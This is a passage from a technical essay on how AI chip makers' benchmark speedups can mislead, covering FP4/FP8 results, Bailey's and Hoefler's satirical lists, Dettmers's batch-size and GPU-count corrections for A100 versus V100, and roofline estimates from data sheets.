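Doubling the memory of the imaginary 80 GB chip raised its best throughput 4.5-fold. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 on the original chip would raise throughput by the same factor, to 3,938 tokens per second. The weights would shrink to 35 GB, leaving 45 GB for caches, enough for 90 users.

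Multiplying the two factors predicts a gain of about 20x for a chip that has both improvements. With 160 GB of memory and 35 GB of weights, the chip can actually serve 250 users and produce 5,469 tokens per second, which is a gain of 6.25x. The prediction is too high because both changes relieve the same shortage of room for caches, so the second change helps less than it would alone. The factor for the number format therefore depends on the order of the changes. It is 4.5 if the engineers change the format first and 1.4 if they add the memory first, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

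Multiplying can also give too low an answer. For example, a chip might need 20 milliseconds to read weights and 10 milliseconds to do arithmetic in each step. If the step lasts as long as the slower job and we ignore the caches, it takes 20 milliseconds.

- Doubling the arithmetic speed alone gains nothing, because the chip still waits for its memory.
- Quadrupling the batch alone raises the arithmetic to 40 milliseconds. The chip does four times the work in twice the time, a gain of 2x.
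- Doing both leaves 20 milliseconds of each job and gains 4x, although the separate factors multiply to only 2x.

In training, settings can also interact through their effects on the model's quality. Stanford DAWN cautions that larger batches, reduced precision and asynchronous updates (in which chips don't wait for one another before changing the weights) can affect each other in complicated ways. A model might tolerate a larger batch or reduced precision alone but train poorly with both, so engineers can't predict from separately measured speedups how long the combination will take to reach a target accuracy.

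If the tester assigns each chip a fixed power, the correction for power accounting can safely be multiplied by any other, because it only changes the unit. Multiplying factors close to 1 also causes little error. If one 10% correction makes another unnecessary, multiplying them gives 1.21 instead of 1.10. Dettmers corrected for batch size and for the number of GPUs, which interact because a GPU with a larger batch works longer between exchanges with its neighbours and so loses a smaller share of its time to them. For large factors, the only good remedy is a test that changes both settings at once. Without such a test, it is more honest to give a range than a single product.

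### The same racks with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers

The number format shows most clearly how much settings can change a result, because SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark has run DeepSeek R1, an open-weight language model, in both formats on the same hardware. The GB200 page uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens by default, and the GB300 page uses prompts of about 1,000. Answers are about 1,000 tokens long on both pages.

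| Rack | Tokens/s per user | FP4, tokens/s per chip | FP8, tokens/s per chip | FP4 / FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 75 | 12,503 | 5,790 | 2.2x |
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 | 9,356 | 3,988 | 2.3x |
| GB200 NVL72 | 164 | 3,995 | 818 | 4.9x |
| GB300 NVL72 | 71 | 11,951 | 3,513 | 3.4x |
| GB300 NVL72 | 128 | 4,793 | 817 | 5.9x |
| GB300 NVL72 | 184 | 959 | 117 | 8.2x |

SemiAnalysis reports maximum gains of 389% more tokens per chip on the GB200 (4.9x in the table) and 720% more on the GB300 (8.2x). A manufacturer that tested two identical GB300 racks, one in FP4 and the other in FP8, could truthfully report that the FP4 rack was eight times as fast.

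The 4-bit peak is twice the 8-bit peak on the GB200's chips and three times the 8-bit peak on the GB300's. All six measured ratios are higher than these peak ratios, some by a lot, so either the format must have affected more than arithmetic or something else must have changed too.

Memory is probably a large part of the explanation. On the imaginary 80 GB chip, generating 44 tokens per second for each user allows 22.7 milliseconds per step, enough time to read 79.5 GB. With 8-bit weights, 9.5 GB of that is left for caches, enough for 19 users. With 4-bit weights, enough is left for 89 users, a gain of 4.7x without any increase in arithmetic speed. At 48 tokens per second, the 8-bit version can serve 5 users and the 4-bit version 75, a gain of 15x. Above 50 tokens per second, the 8-bit version can't serve anyone, so the ratio has no upper limit.

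The measured ratios follow the same pattern. They are closest to the ratio of peaks at the lowest interactivity, where large batches keep the arithmetic units busier, and they grow as users demand faster answers. At the slowest of the three operating points on the GB200, the FP4 tests handled about 1,090 requests at once and the FP8 tests about 649. At the fastest, the FP4 tests handled 164 and the FP8 tests 27.

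The serving software differs as well. SemiAnalysis uses the best available configuration for each format, which may include speculative decoding, where a fast predictor drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one pass. A single read of the weights can then yield more than one token. If engineers have tuned speculative decoding for FP4 but not for FP8, part of the 8.2x comes from their work rather than from the format. The published ratios can't separate the two effects, but a test of both formats with the same speculative decoding setup would.

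The ratios also don't hold accuracy fixed. SemiAnalysis refers readers to a separate set of evaluations for accuracy. The 8.2x figure is a speedup for the same service only if the customer's work comes out equally well in FP4.

This table is also unsuitable for comparing the two racks with each other. At a little over 70 tokens per second per user, the newer GB300 appears 4% slower than the GB200 in FP4 and 39% slower in FP8, probably because the GB200 was tested with longer prompts. The throughput figures appear to include prompt tokens, which take little compute to process, so longer prompts raise the total.

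At the GB300's fastest operating point, FP4 lowers the listed cost per million tokens from $5.486 to $0.669, a saving of 88%. SemiAnalysis describes this as 720% cheaper, but no price can fall by more than 100%.

### Bailey's twelve ways and the rules that followed

Most of these tricks are older than AI chips. In the early 1990s, builders of parallel supercomputers were struggling to beat conventional machines made by Cray. Bailey (1991), in *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results*, collected the methods that scientists used to make their results look better, and presented them as helpful advice. The article was a joke, but Bailey, who worked at NASA, had taken the methods from recent papers and talks. Most of them have a modern equivalent:

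| Bailey's advice | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Compare your 32-bit results with other people's 64-bit results | Google's comparison of Ironwood's 8-bit peak with El Capitan's 64-bit test result |
| Present the speed of an inner kernel as the speed of the whole application | Quoting the speed of matrix multiplication as the speed of a model |
| Scale up the problem with the number of processors, and don't mention it | Giving the larger system larger batches |
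| Project results linearly to a full system | Multiplying one chip's measured speed by the number of chips in a rack |
| Compare with old code on an obsolete system | Testing the baseline with the software from its launch |
| Count operations that the best method wouldn't need | Including repeated computation in utilisation |
| Pick an algorithm that runs at a high rate but takes longer to reach the solution | Reporting examples per second for a batch size that needs more examples |

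Bailey's satirical advice also included timing the new machine when it is idle and the old one when it is busy, then publishing the new machine's best time and the old machine's worst. If all else failed, he suggested showing pictures and videos instead of discussing performance.

Torsten Hoefler, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, wrote a deep-learning version in November 2018 and presented it in talks such as *High-Performance Communication in Machine Learning* (2019) and *Performance Reproducibility in HPC and Deep Learning* (2019). Its main new subject is accuracy. Supercomputer users had nearly always worked with 64-bit numbers, so a fast machine still had to produce a precise answer. Neural networks tolerate much less precision, so a tester can gain speed by giving up accuracy. Hoefler's first two pieces of advice are to ignore accuracy when scaling up and not to report accuracy on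 test data.

Several of Hoefler's other items apply directly to chips. One is to compare outdated hardware with special-purpose hardware. His 2018 example used a Tesla K20, a GPU from 2012, as the baseline. Another is to report the highest operation count possible, whatever kind of operation that means counting. By counting every transistor that switches, he credited his laptop with an "exaop", a billion billion operations per second. A third, which he thought especially hard to catch, is to use unreasonably large inputs. A small picture of a cat takes about a billion operations to process and a huge one about a trillion. The huge one keeps the chip busy and the operation count high, but the small one is enough to recognize the cat. Testers of language models have a similar choice when they set the prompt length.

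In *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, Hoefler and Belli (2015) proposed twelve rules for reporting performance, based partly on a random sample of 120 papers from three leading conferences between 2011 and 2014. Of these papers, 25 reported no performance results. By Hoefler's account, most of the papers described their hardware but not their software. Of the 39 that reported a speedup, 15 didn't give the baseline's performance. Reporting in the sample didn't improve significantly over the four years.

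Their first rule is to state what the base case is and how fast it ran in absolute terms. More generally, anyone who publishes a ratio should also publish the numbers behind it. The GB300 results show why. As speed rose from 71 to 184 tokens per second per user, FP4 output per chip fell 12-fold, while FP8 output per chip fell 30-fold to 117 tokens per second. The ratio of FP4 to FP8 output rose to 8.2x because the FP8 baseline fell so far, at a speed where few operators would choose to run it. A reader who saw only the ratio might think this was the best result in the table, but both formats produced their fewest tokens per chip there.

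Other rules concern variation between runs. Only 15 papers in the sample mentioned any measure of it, and only two gave confidence intervals. Hoefler and Belli also advise testers to check whether an average is useful, since some problems call for a percentile. This matters for any service that promises a minimum speed. Two systems can both average 60 tokens per second per user even though one in ten users of one system gets only 20.

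Researchers still use this work. *Benchmarking data science* (2022) is Hoefler's own update, with a recommendation for each fallacy. *Large-Scale Linear Energy System Optimization* (2025), a review of methods for modelling energy systems, recommends the 2015 rules for evaluating such experiments. *Thinflow* (2026), a paper on organizing benchmark campaigns, cites both satirical lists and the rules. But these are conventions among scientists, and a company that publishes a speedup on its own blog can ignore them.

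## Correcting a published speedup for batch size and number of GPUs

Readers can try to estimate what a manufacturer's result would have been if it had tested the chips on equal terms. Dettmers did this for NVIDIA's comparison of the A100 with the V100, correcting the published speedups for batch size and number of GPUs. He based both corrections mostly on NVIDIA's own data.

Dettmers's *What to Buy for Deep Learning*, a retranslated copy of the September 2020 edition of his guide, already has both corrections and the same three results as the 2023 edition. In 2023 he added the H100 to the sentence about NVIDIA's benchmarks and put Ada and Hopper, then NVIDIA's newest generations, in the headings, but he didn't change the numbers under those headings. They compare the A100 with the V100, so they don't give an estimate for the H100, a Hopper chip.

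The guide links to NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance* for the benchmarks. NVIDIA has since replaced that page's contents, and the A100 and V100 tables are gone. Dettmers didn't print the benchmark results he started from, so nobody can retrace his exact calculation from what is left. But NVIDIA's documentation for individual models still has results from 2020 and 2021 for all three networks he used.

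### The correction for batch size

In NVIDIA's data, doubling the batch size raised throughput by 13.6% for convolutional networks, which were the usual choice for images. Dettmers timed a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on his own RTX Titan graphics card and got a 13.5% increase. The match surprised him, and he took it as a sign that the estimate was robust.

If every doubling has the same effect, the correction for any other difference in batch size follows from it. Making a batch r times as large takes log₂ r doublings, so throughput rises by a factor of

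1.136^(log₂ r) = r^(log₂ 1.136) = r^0.18

In other words, throughput is proportional to batch size raised to the power 0.18. Dettmers doesn't state this rule, but he would need something like it whenever one batch isn't exactly twice the other. A batch four times as large multiplies throughput by 1.29, and one eight times as large multiplies it by 1.47.

### The correction for the number of GPUs

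The A100 has faster links than the V100, so eight A100s spend less time exchanging results than eight V100s do. Comparing the two in groups of eight therefore makes the A100 chip itself look better than comparing one of each.

Dettmers estimated from NVIDIA's data that eight A100s have "5% lower overhead" than eight V100s for image networks. In his example, going from one GPU to eight gives a speedup of 7.00x for A100s and 6.67x for V100s.

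The 5% matches this example only if it means the ratio of the two speedups, 7.00 / 6.67 = 1.05. Overhead normally means the share of the ideal eightfold speedup that a system loses, which is 12.5% for the A100s and 16.6% for the V100s. By that measure, the A100s' overhead is lower by four percentage points, or about a quarter of the V100s' overhead. The correction for image networks is therefore to divide the published speedup by 1.05. For transformers, Dettmers gives 7%, so the divisor is 1.07.

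Suppose a manufacturer publishes a speedup of 2.0x for eight new GPUs over eight old ones on an image network, but the new GPUs used twice the batch size.

2.0 / 1.136 / 1.05 = 1.68x

The advertised gain of 100% shrinks to 68%.

When a manufacturer also publishes results for one GPU of each type, a reader can use the one-GPU speedup directly instead of making the second correction. Dividing the eight-GPU speedup by the ratio of the two scaling figures would give the same number.

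### NVIDIA's 2020 results, corrected

NVIDIA disclosed its batch sizes, but in small print. *A100 Performance* (Hinsche, 2020), a set of NVIDIA slides, compares the A100 and V100 on nine training tasks in 16-bit arithmetic. The A100 had the larger batch on four tasks, with speedups from 1.7x to 2.7x. The batches were equal on three tasks and the V100's was slightly larger on one, and speedups on these four ranged from 1.4x to 2.0x. The slide gives no batch size for the ninth task. Dettmers's complaint about batch sizes therefore applies to about half of this chart. His complaint about different numbers of GPUs doesn't apply, since each task was run on the same number of A100s as V100s.

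The documentation has more exact figures. NVIDIA trained SE-ResNeXt101, an image classifier and one of Dettmers's three networks. The training used mixed precision, which means mostly 16-bit arithmetic. Eight A100s processed 7,230 images per second with a batch of 256 on each GPU, and eight V100s processed 3,360 with a batch of 96 on each. The uncorrected speedup is 2.15x, and the batch ratio of 2.67 gives a correction factor of 1.20.

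2.15 / 1.20 / 1.05 = 1.71x

The table applies the same steps to ResNeXt101, which is closely related to that network, and to the English-to-German translation model in NVIDIA's *Transformer for PyTorch*. For ResNeXt101, NVIDIA used exactly twice the batch size on the A100. Two rows come from Hinsche's slides. Batch sizes are per GPU, in images for the first three rows and in tokens for the transformer.

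| Network | Uncorrected speedup | Batch size, A100 / V100 | Batch factor | GPU-count factor | Corrected | Dettmers's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt101 | 2.04x | 256 / 128 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.71x | none |
| SE-ResNeXt101 | 2.15x | 256 / 96 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.71x | 1.43x |
| Mask R-CNN (slides) | 1.7x | 16 / 4 | 1.29 | 1.05 | 1.3x | 1.47x |
| Transformer | 2.61x | 10,240 / 5,120 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 2.15x | 1.70x |
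| Transformer (slides) | 2.7x | 13,312 / 5,120 | 1.19 | 1.07 | 2.1x | 1.70x |

The method is self-consistent, because the two transformer rows have different batch ratios but end up almost equal. NVIDIA's one-GPU results for SE-ResNeXt101 also confirm the factor of 1.05, since eight A100s were 7.41 times as fast as one, and eight V100s were 7.07 times as fast as one. But three rows come out about a fifth or more above the speedups Dettmers printed, and the fourth, Mask R-CNN, comes out below. He may have started from tests with different software or batch sizes.

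### The results and the 1.73x estimate

Dettmers expected a 1.73x speedup from memory bandwidth alone (1,555 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the V100). His transformer result, 1.70x, is within 2% of this. His results for the two image networks, 1.43x and 1.47x, are about 15% below it. He suggested several possible reasons for this shortfall, including smaller matrices, the work of preparing images for matrix multiplication, and layers too small to keep the chip busy.

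The agreement was less close in the 2020 edition, where he added 2–5% for the A100's larger fast memory and 1–3% for its better Tensor Cores, which gave an expected speedup of 1.78x to 1.87x. He had dropped these additions by 2023.

A more serious problem is that 1.70x is probably too low. NVIDIA also ran the transformer on a V100 with 32 GB of memory, enough for the same batch size as the A100. One A100 processed 82,618 tokens per second and one of these V100s processed 40,163, a speedup of 2.06x with no correction for batch size or number of GPUs. The correction in the table, which starts from the 16 GB V100 and its smaller batch, gave 2.15x, only about 4% too high. The match between Dettmers's own result and the bandwidth estimate therefore looks like a coincidence. The measured 2.06x falls between the 1.73x increase in bandwidth and the 2.5x increase in peak 16-bit speed.

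His figure for Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines the objects in a picture, is more reliable. NVIDIA's *Mask R-CNN for PyTorch* gives results for both chips with a batch of 12, using software from late 2021. One A100 processed 24 images per second and one V100 processed 16, a speedup of 1.5x. With eight GPUs, the speedup was 1.55x.

The cloud company Lambda measured both chips itself, though it was selling A100 servers at the time. Its *A100 vs V100 Deep Learning Benchmarks* gives mixed-precision speedups of 1.6x for image networks and 2.6x for language models. Dettmers's image figures are therefore roughly right, or a little low. For language models, both Lambda and NVIDIA measured larger A100 speedups than he gave.

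### A full chip gains nothing from a larger batch

The power law has no upper limit, but a chip does. Once its arithmetic units are busy all the time, a larger batch just takes proportionally longer. NVIDIA measured this on one V100 running SE-ResNeXt101 on new images, without training:

| Batch size | Images per second | Gain over half the batch | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 232 | 98% | 35 ms |
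| 16 | 459 | 98% | 35 ms |
| 32 | 871 | 90% | 38 ms |
| 64 | 1,416 | 63% | 47 ms |
| 128 | 1,533 | 8% | 87 ms |
| 256 | 1,576 | 3% | 171 ms |

Up to a batch size of 32, the chip takes almost the same time regardless of the number of images, so doubling the batch nearly doubles throughput. Above 64, the chip is fully used, and larger batches add little throughput. No doubling in the table raises throughput by close to 13.6%. Training has a different curve, but it must also flatten once the chip is fully used.

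A simple model shows how much this matters for the correction. Suppose each batch takes a fixed time a plus a time b for every example:

throughput = B / (a + bB)

If one doubling of the batch size gains 13.6%, then in this model the previous doubling gained 24%, and the next two gain 7% and 4%. Two doublings from the same starting point give 1.136 × 1.073 = 1.22, while the power law gives 1.29. Before any correction for the number of GPUs, the model would reduce a published 2.0x speedup to 1.64x, and the power law would reduce it to 1.55x. The power law removes too much when the chips are nearly full and too little when they are mostly idle.

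A reader needs a few throughput figures at different batch sizes to tell which case applies, and those figures make a general percentage unnecessary.

### Other networks and other chips gain different amounts

Dettmers infers a general rule from the agreement between image networks in NVIDIA's tests and one transformer on his own card, but NVIDIA's transformer results don't fit the rule. Doubling the batch from 5,120 to 10,240 tokens raised a V100's throughput by 20%, from 33,468 to 40,163 tokens per second. The two measurements come from different servers, one with the 16 GB version of the chip and one with the 32 GB version. This probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because the two versions differed by less than 1% on SE-ResNeXt101 with equal batches.

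NVIDIA's *Mask R-CNN for TensorFlow2* has the widest spread. It gives mixed-precision throughput for two batch sizes, on one GPU and on eight:

| System | Images/s, batch of 2 | Images/s, batch of 4 | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | 18.26 | 28.58 | 57% |
| One V100 | 14.47 | 19.35 | 34% |
| Eight A100s | 87.31 | 114.45 | 31% |
| Eight V100s | 53.40 | 58.33 | 9% |

The A100 has more arithmetic units than the V100 and benefits more from a larger batch, so a single percentage can't correct for batch size when comparing them. Suppose a manufacturer compares one A100 at a batch of 4 with one V100 at a batch of 2 and publishes 28.58 / 14.47 = 1.98x. Reducing the A100's batch to 2 removes a 57% gain and leaves 1.26x. Raising the V100's batch to 4 instead gives the V100 a 34% gain and leaves 1.48x. Both are correct speedups at equal batch size. Dividing 1.98 by 1.136 gives 1.74x,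 which is wrong for either batch size.

A corrected speedup should be reported with the batch size it applies to. For a buyer, that should be the batch size they would use.

### The two corrections affect each other

Dettmers corrects for batch size and number of GPUs by dividing by a separate factor for each, which assumes that neither factor depends on the other setting. But on Mask R-CNN, the gain from a larger batch on the A100 falls from 57% on one GPU to 31% on eight.

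Suppose NVIDIA had advertised eight A100s at a batch of 4 against eight V100s at a batch of 2. The speedup would be 114.45 / 53.40 = 2.14x. For one GPU of each type and a batch of 2, the measured speedup is 1.26x. Three ways of correcting the advertised figure give very different answers:

- Dettmers's general factors give 2.14 / 1.136 / 1.05 = 1.80x, which is 42% too high.
- Factors measured on this network, but with the batch gain taken from one GPU, give 2.14 / 1.57 / 1.30 = 1.06x (with unrounded inputs), which is 16% too low.
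- Using the batch gain from eight GPUs instead gives 2.14 / 1.31 / 1.30 = 1.26x, the measured value.

The last calculation works because each factor is calculated for the setup that remains after the previous correction. But anyone who has the measurements it requires wouldn't need the correction.

In this extreme case, eight A100s were only four to five times as fast as one on this neural network, and they scaled worse with the larger batch. If the links between GPUs were the main limit, a larger batch should have helped, since the GPUs would exchange results less often per image. Something else probably limited the speed, perhaps the processors that prepare the images.

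For networks that scale well, the interaction is much smaller. On the transformer, doubling the batch gained 20% on one V100 and 21% on eight. But even for these networks, the factor for the number of GPUs isn't constant. The ratio of 1.05 from the SE-ResNeXt101 documentation was for the TensorFlow library and software from June 2020. With the PyTorch library and software from March 2021, NVIDIA got 6.8x from eight A100s and between 6.7x and 6.8x from eight V100s, so the A100's advantage in scaling had vanished. The links between the GPUs were the same, so the 5% depended on the software as well as the hardware.

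### Software, number formats and the seller's own data

The method does not correct for software, which can affect the speedup more than the factors it does correct for. NVIDIA reported that a server with eight V100s became 2.1 times faster at fine-tuning BERT-Large, an early language model, between its March and June 2020 software releases. That gain is larger than any of the three speedups Dettmers calculated for the A100. Anyone who tested the V100 in March and the A100 in June would have attributed all of it to the A100.

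Software differences can also be hard to spot. In its tables of training throughput for ResNeXt101, NVIDIA marks the A100's results as using XLA, which compiles a network into faster code, but doesn't mark the V100's. NVIDIA more likely left out the label than trained the V100 without XLA, because its tables of the V100's training times for the same network mention XLA. The speeds fit this too. ResNeXt101 trained 19% faster than SE-ResNeXt101 on the V100 and 16% faster on the A100, and NVIDIA marks SE-ResNeXt101 as using XLA on both chips. If the V100 did train ResNeXt101 without XLA, the corrected 1.71x could be far too high. In NVIDIA's inference tests of the same network, XLA raised a V100's throughput by 41% at a batch of 128.

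Using different number formats on the two chips can double a published speedup. In Hinsche's chart of training with 16-bit numbers on both the V100 and the A100, the highest speedup is 2.8x, for BERT. Another chart in the same slides shows 5.8x for BERT, but there the V100 used ordinary 32-bit numbers and the A100 used TF32, a format with the range of 32-bit numbers but the precision of 16-bit ones. Dettmers's corrections wouldn't reduce 5.8x to 2.8x. A third chart shows 6.9x for inference with BERT-Large at a batch size of one on each chip. His batch-size correction would leave that figure unchanged, even though the V100 used 16-bit numbers and the A100 used 8-bit ones.

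It is mostly reasonable to correct NVIDIA's published speedup with the company's own figures. NVIDIA had an interest in the headline speedup but little reason to distort how throughput changes with batch size on a single chip, and it publishes its test commands so that others can repeat the tests. Its documentation even includes the equal-batch results that reduce the transformer's speedup from 2.47x to 2.06x on one GPU.

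The method can't detect whether NVIDIA's engineers tuned their programs more carefully for the A100 than for the V100. Such tuning would improve every A100 figure in the tables, so dividing one by another wouldn't reveal it. Dettmers's only outside measurement, of the transformer on his RTX Titan, checks the effect of batch size but not the speed of the V100.

### From data-center chips to gaming cards

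Dettmers warned that the data-center figures may not apply to gaming cards, because NVIDIA had in the past "sneaked unannounced performance degradations" into them. He listed reduced use of the Tensor Cores, fans designed for gaming, and a block on direct transfers between GPUs.

People had already found one such limit on the Tensor Cores of the RTX 30 series, the gaming cards of the A100's generation. It also applied to the top card, the RTX 3090, although the earlier RTX Titan did not have it. In January 2023, Dettmers knew of no such limits on the RTX 40 series but thought they were possible.

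These limits affect both corrections. A card with slower Tensor Cores reaches full utilization at a smaller batch size, so it gains less from a larger one. A card that can't send data directly to other cards loses more time in a group of eight, so a buyer can't apply to it a factor of 1.05 derived from two data-center systems with fast links. An estimate for a gaming card therefore needs at least one measurement on that card.

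### What changes for language-model inference

Throughput can be used to measure speed in training, because nobody waits for a particular example. In inference, a larger batch also slows each user's answers, and a correction that adjusts only total output leaves this out. For example, if doubling the number of users raises total output by only 13.6%, each user's speed falls to 1.136 / 2 = 57% of what it was.

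The 13.6% is also far too low for a model that writes one token at a time. On the imaginary 80 GB chip with 70 GB of weights and 0.5 GB of cache per user, going from 10 users to 20 raises total output by 88%, from 467 to 875 tokens per second, while each user's output speed falls by only 6%. Dividing a published speedup by 1.136 would leave most of the larger batch's effect in the result.

Using the right percentage wouldn't solve the problem, because equal batch size is often the wrong basis for comparison. NVIDIA's tests of its translation transformer show why. They give throughput and average waiting time on one GPU with 16-bit numbers:

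| Batch size (tokens) | A100, tokens/s | A100, wait | V100, tokens/s | V100, wait | Speedup at equal batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 721 | 0.35 s | 520 | 0.48 s | 1.4x |
| 512 | 1,357 | 0.38 s | 1,003 | 0.52 s | 1.4x |
| 1,024 | 2,590 | 0.40 s | 1,862 | 0.56 s | 1.4x |
| 2,560 | 5,092 | 0.50 s | 3,596 | 0.72 s | 1.4x |
| 10,240 | 9,653 | 0.99 s | 7,464 | 1.28 s | 1.3x |

When both chips use the same batch size, the A100 is 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the V100 at every size tested. But if an operator promises an average wait of no more than 0.52 seconds, the largest tested batch that meets the limit is 512 on the V100 and 2,560 on the A100. At those sizes, the V100 produces 1,003 tokens per second and the A100 produces 5,092, a speedup of 5.1x. If the operator allows 0.72 seconds, the V100 can also use a batch of 2,560, and most of the A100's advantage disappears.

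The 5.1x is high because the V100 needs almost half a second even for the smallest batch, so the promised response time leaves little room for a larger one. This is a small translation model from 2020, and the ratio for a current chatbot would be different. But the faster chip is what lets the operator use a larger batch here, so dividing out the difference in batch size would remove a real benefit.

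For language models, the same-service speedup is the better measure. It compares the systems at equal interactivity, so their batch sizes can differ without correction.

A fixed adjustment of 5% or 7% can't account for the number of GPUs. Linking more chips changes both the speed per user and the number of users, and the gain depends on the interactivity, as it did for the GB200 NVL72 and the B200. Throughput per chip should therefore come from the group size that an operator would use at the chosen interactivity.

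Manufacturers don't always publish enough data to make this correction. If they give total throughput and the number of simultaneous requests for both systems, a reader can at least estimate the speed per user by dividing throughput by requests. A new system with twice the throughput and four times the requests gives each user half the speed. The published 2x is therefore not a speedup for the same service, and applying a correction factor for batch size can't make it one.

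## Predicting speed from specifications

When a manufacturer publishes too little to correct its benchmark results, or hasn't shipped the chip yet, a buyer can still estimate the chip's speed from its data sheet. The usual starting point is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009) described in *Roofline* for ordinary multicore processors. The model uses a chip's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth to calculate an upper limit on a program's speed.

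### The roofline and its crossover point

A program's operational intensity is the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The chip can't calculate faster than its peak, and it can't work on data that hasn't arrived yet. So

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit slopes upward and then goes flat, like a roof. The crossover point is the intensity at which the slope meets the flat part:

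crossover point = peak arithmetic rate / memory bandwidth

Below it the chip waits for memory, and above it the arithmetic units are the limit. For 16-bit numbers, the data-sheet values give

- A100 (80 GB): 312 trillion / 2.04 trillion = 153 operations per byte
- H100: 989 trillion / 3.35 trillion = 295 operations per byte

Peak speeds on data sheets are easy to confuse because some assume sparsity and others don't. NVIDIA's A100 data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second, then 624 with an asterisk for sparsity. Its H100 data sheet lists only the figure with the asterisk, 1,979. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100's peak without sparsity as about 989. Comparing the first number on each sheet would suggest that the H100 has 6.3 times the A100's arithmetic speed, when the real ratio is 3.2.

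### Generating tokens and reading prompts

Suppose a language model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 16 GB. Each token takes about 16 billion operations. If the chip reads the weights once and uses them for n tokens, it does about n operations per byte, so the crossover points above are also token counts. The table gives the time for one pass through the weights, ignoring users' caches.

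| Tokens per pass | A100 | H100 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one user's next token) | 7.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 1.64x |
| 64 (64 users) | 7.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 1.64x |
| 200 | 10.3 ms | 4.8 ms | 2.15x |
| 400 | 20.5 ms | 6.5 ms | 3.17x |
| 4,000 (a long prompt) | 205 ms | 65 ms | 3.17x |

With few users, the speed of both chips is limited by how fast they can read weights from memory, so the H100's speedup over the A100 equals the ratio of their bandwidths, 3.35 / 2.04 = 1.64. When the chips process a long prompt, they handle thousands of tokens per pass and are limited by arithmetic, so the speedup equals the ratio of their peak arithmetic rates. Between 153 and 295 tokens per pass, the A100 is limited by arithmetic and the H100 is still limited by memory bandwidth, so the speedup rises from the first ratio to the second.

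Real token generation rarely reaches that part of the table, because each user's cache serves only that user. If a cache takes 0.5 GB, an 80 GB chip has room for 128 users, and each step then reads the full 80 GB. The chip performs only 26 operations per byte, far below either crossover point, so the speedup stays at 1.64x however many users the operator adds.

Training resembles the bottom of the table, since a batch contains many thousands of tokens. The ratio of peaks still overstates the speedup, because faster arithmetic units are harder to keep busy. If training reaches 50% of peak on the A100 and 40% on the H100 (invented figures), the speedup is 2.5x instead of the 3.2x ratio of peaks.

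Under the roofline model, the speedup from one chip to another always lies between the ratio of their memory bandwidths and the ratio of their peak compute rates. These two ratios give a good first range for any new chip. The measured speedup can fall outside that range if a program comes closer to the model's performance limit on one chip than on the other.

### When bandwidth alone is enough

Dettmers called memory bandwidth one of the best single indicators of a GPU's speed. From bandwidth, he estimated that the A100 would be 1.73x as fast as the V100. This was about 15% off in both NVIDIA tests that used equal batch sizes, too high for Mask R-CNN and too low for the translation transformer.

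It worked this well partly because the two ratios were not far apart for that pair of chips. They can be much further apart:

| Chips compared | Bandwidth ratio | Ratio of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB) / V100 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| H100 / A100 (80 GB) | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| GB200 / H100, per chip | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Vera Rubin / GB200, per chip, 4-bit peaks | 2.4 | 5 |
| H20 / H800 | 1.2 | 0.15 |

Memory bandwidth and peak 16-bit speed give nearly the same estimate of the GB200's gain over the H100. For Vera Rubin, using bandwidth would underestimate the gain in prompt processing by up to half, and using peak 4-bit speed would overestimate the gain in token generation by a factor of two.

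The clearest case is the H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with 20% more memory bandwidth than the H800 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. Judging by bandwidth, the H20 should be 20% faster, which is a fair guess for generating tokens with few users. For training, which depends more on arithmetic speed, it would be nearly seven times slower.

### What the simple model leaves out

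In *PipeWeave*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared roofline predictions with measured speeds. For matrix multiplication, the error was 11% on the H20 and 127% on the H800, where the roofline greatly overestimated the speed. The H20 has so little arithmetic capacity that its memory can easily keep its arithmetic units busy, while the H800 would need nearly perfect scheduling to get close to its peak.

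The roofline assumes that data comes from main memory, but a chip also keeps recently used data in a smaller, faster cache. Dettmers notes that NVIDIA's RTX 40 series has a 72 MB cache, while the previous series has 6 MB. The matrices for training BERT-Large fit in the larger cache, and he estimates that this makes multiplying them 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth don't account for this speedup.

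A GPU's speed depends partly on how evenly work divides among its processing units. The A100 has 108 of these units and the H100 has 132. To multiply matrices, a GPU splits the work into blocks and assigns them to the units. If each unit takes one block at a time, a job of 132 blocks needs one round on the H100 and two on the A100, where most units sit idle in the second round. A job of 108 blocks needs one round on both, leaving 24 of the H100's units idle.

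**Communication.** Chips that share a model usually exchange partial results twice per layer. Yao and colleagues estimate the time for each exchange among P chips as

startup delay + 2(P − 1)/P × message size / link bandwidth

When chips generate one user's next token, the messages between them are tiny, so most of the time each exchange takes is startup delay. Suppose eight H100s share a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights and 80 layers, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds to start (an invented figure). Reading the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds and the 160 exchanges, two per layer, add 1.6 milliseconds, for a total of 6.8. Eight new chips with twice the memory bandwidth and the same startup delay would need 2.6 + 1.6 = 4.2 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.6x instead of 2x.

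Memory capacity limits the batch size and also determines how many chips must communicate. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator and found that one 70-billion-weight model needs from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the type. Chips from the company Groq, which keep all their data in small, fast on-chip memory, were among the best for generating tokens when communication overhead was ignored, but not when it was realistically included.

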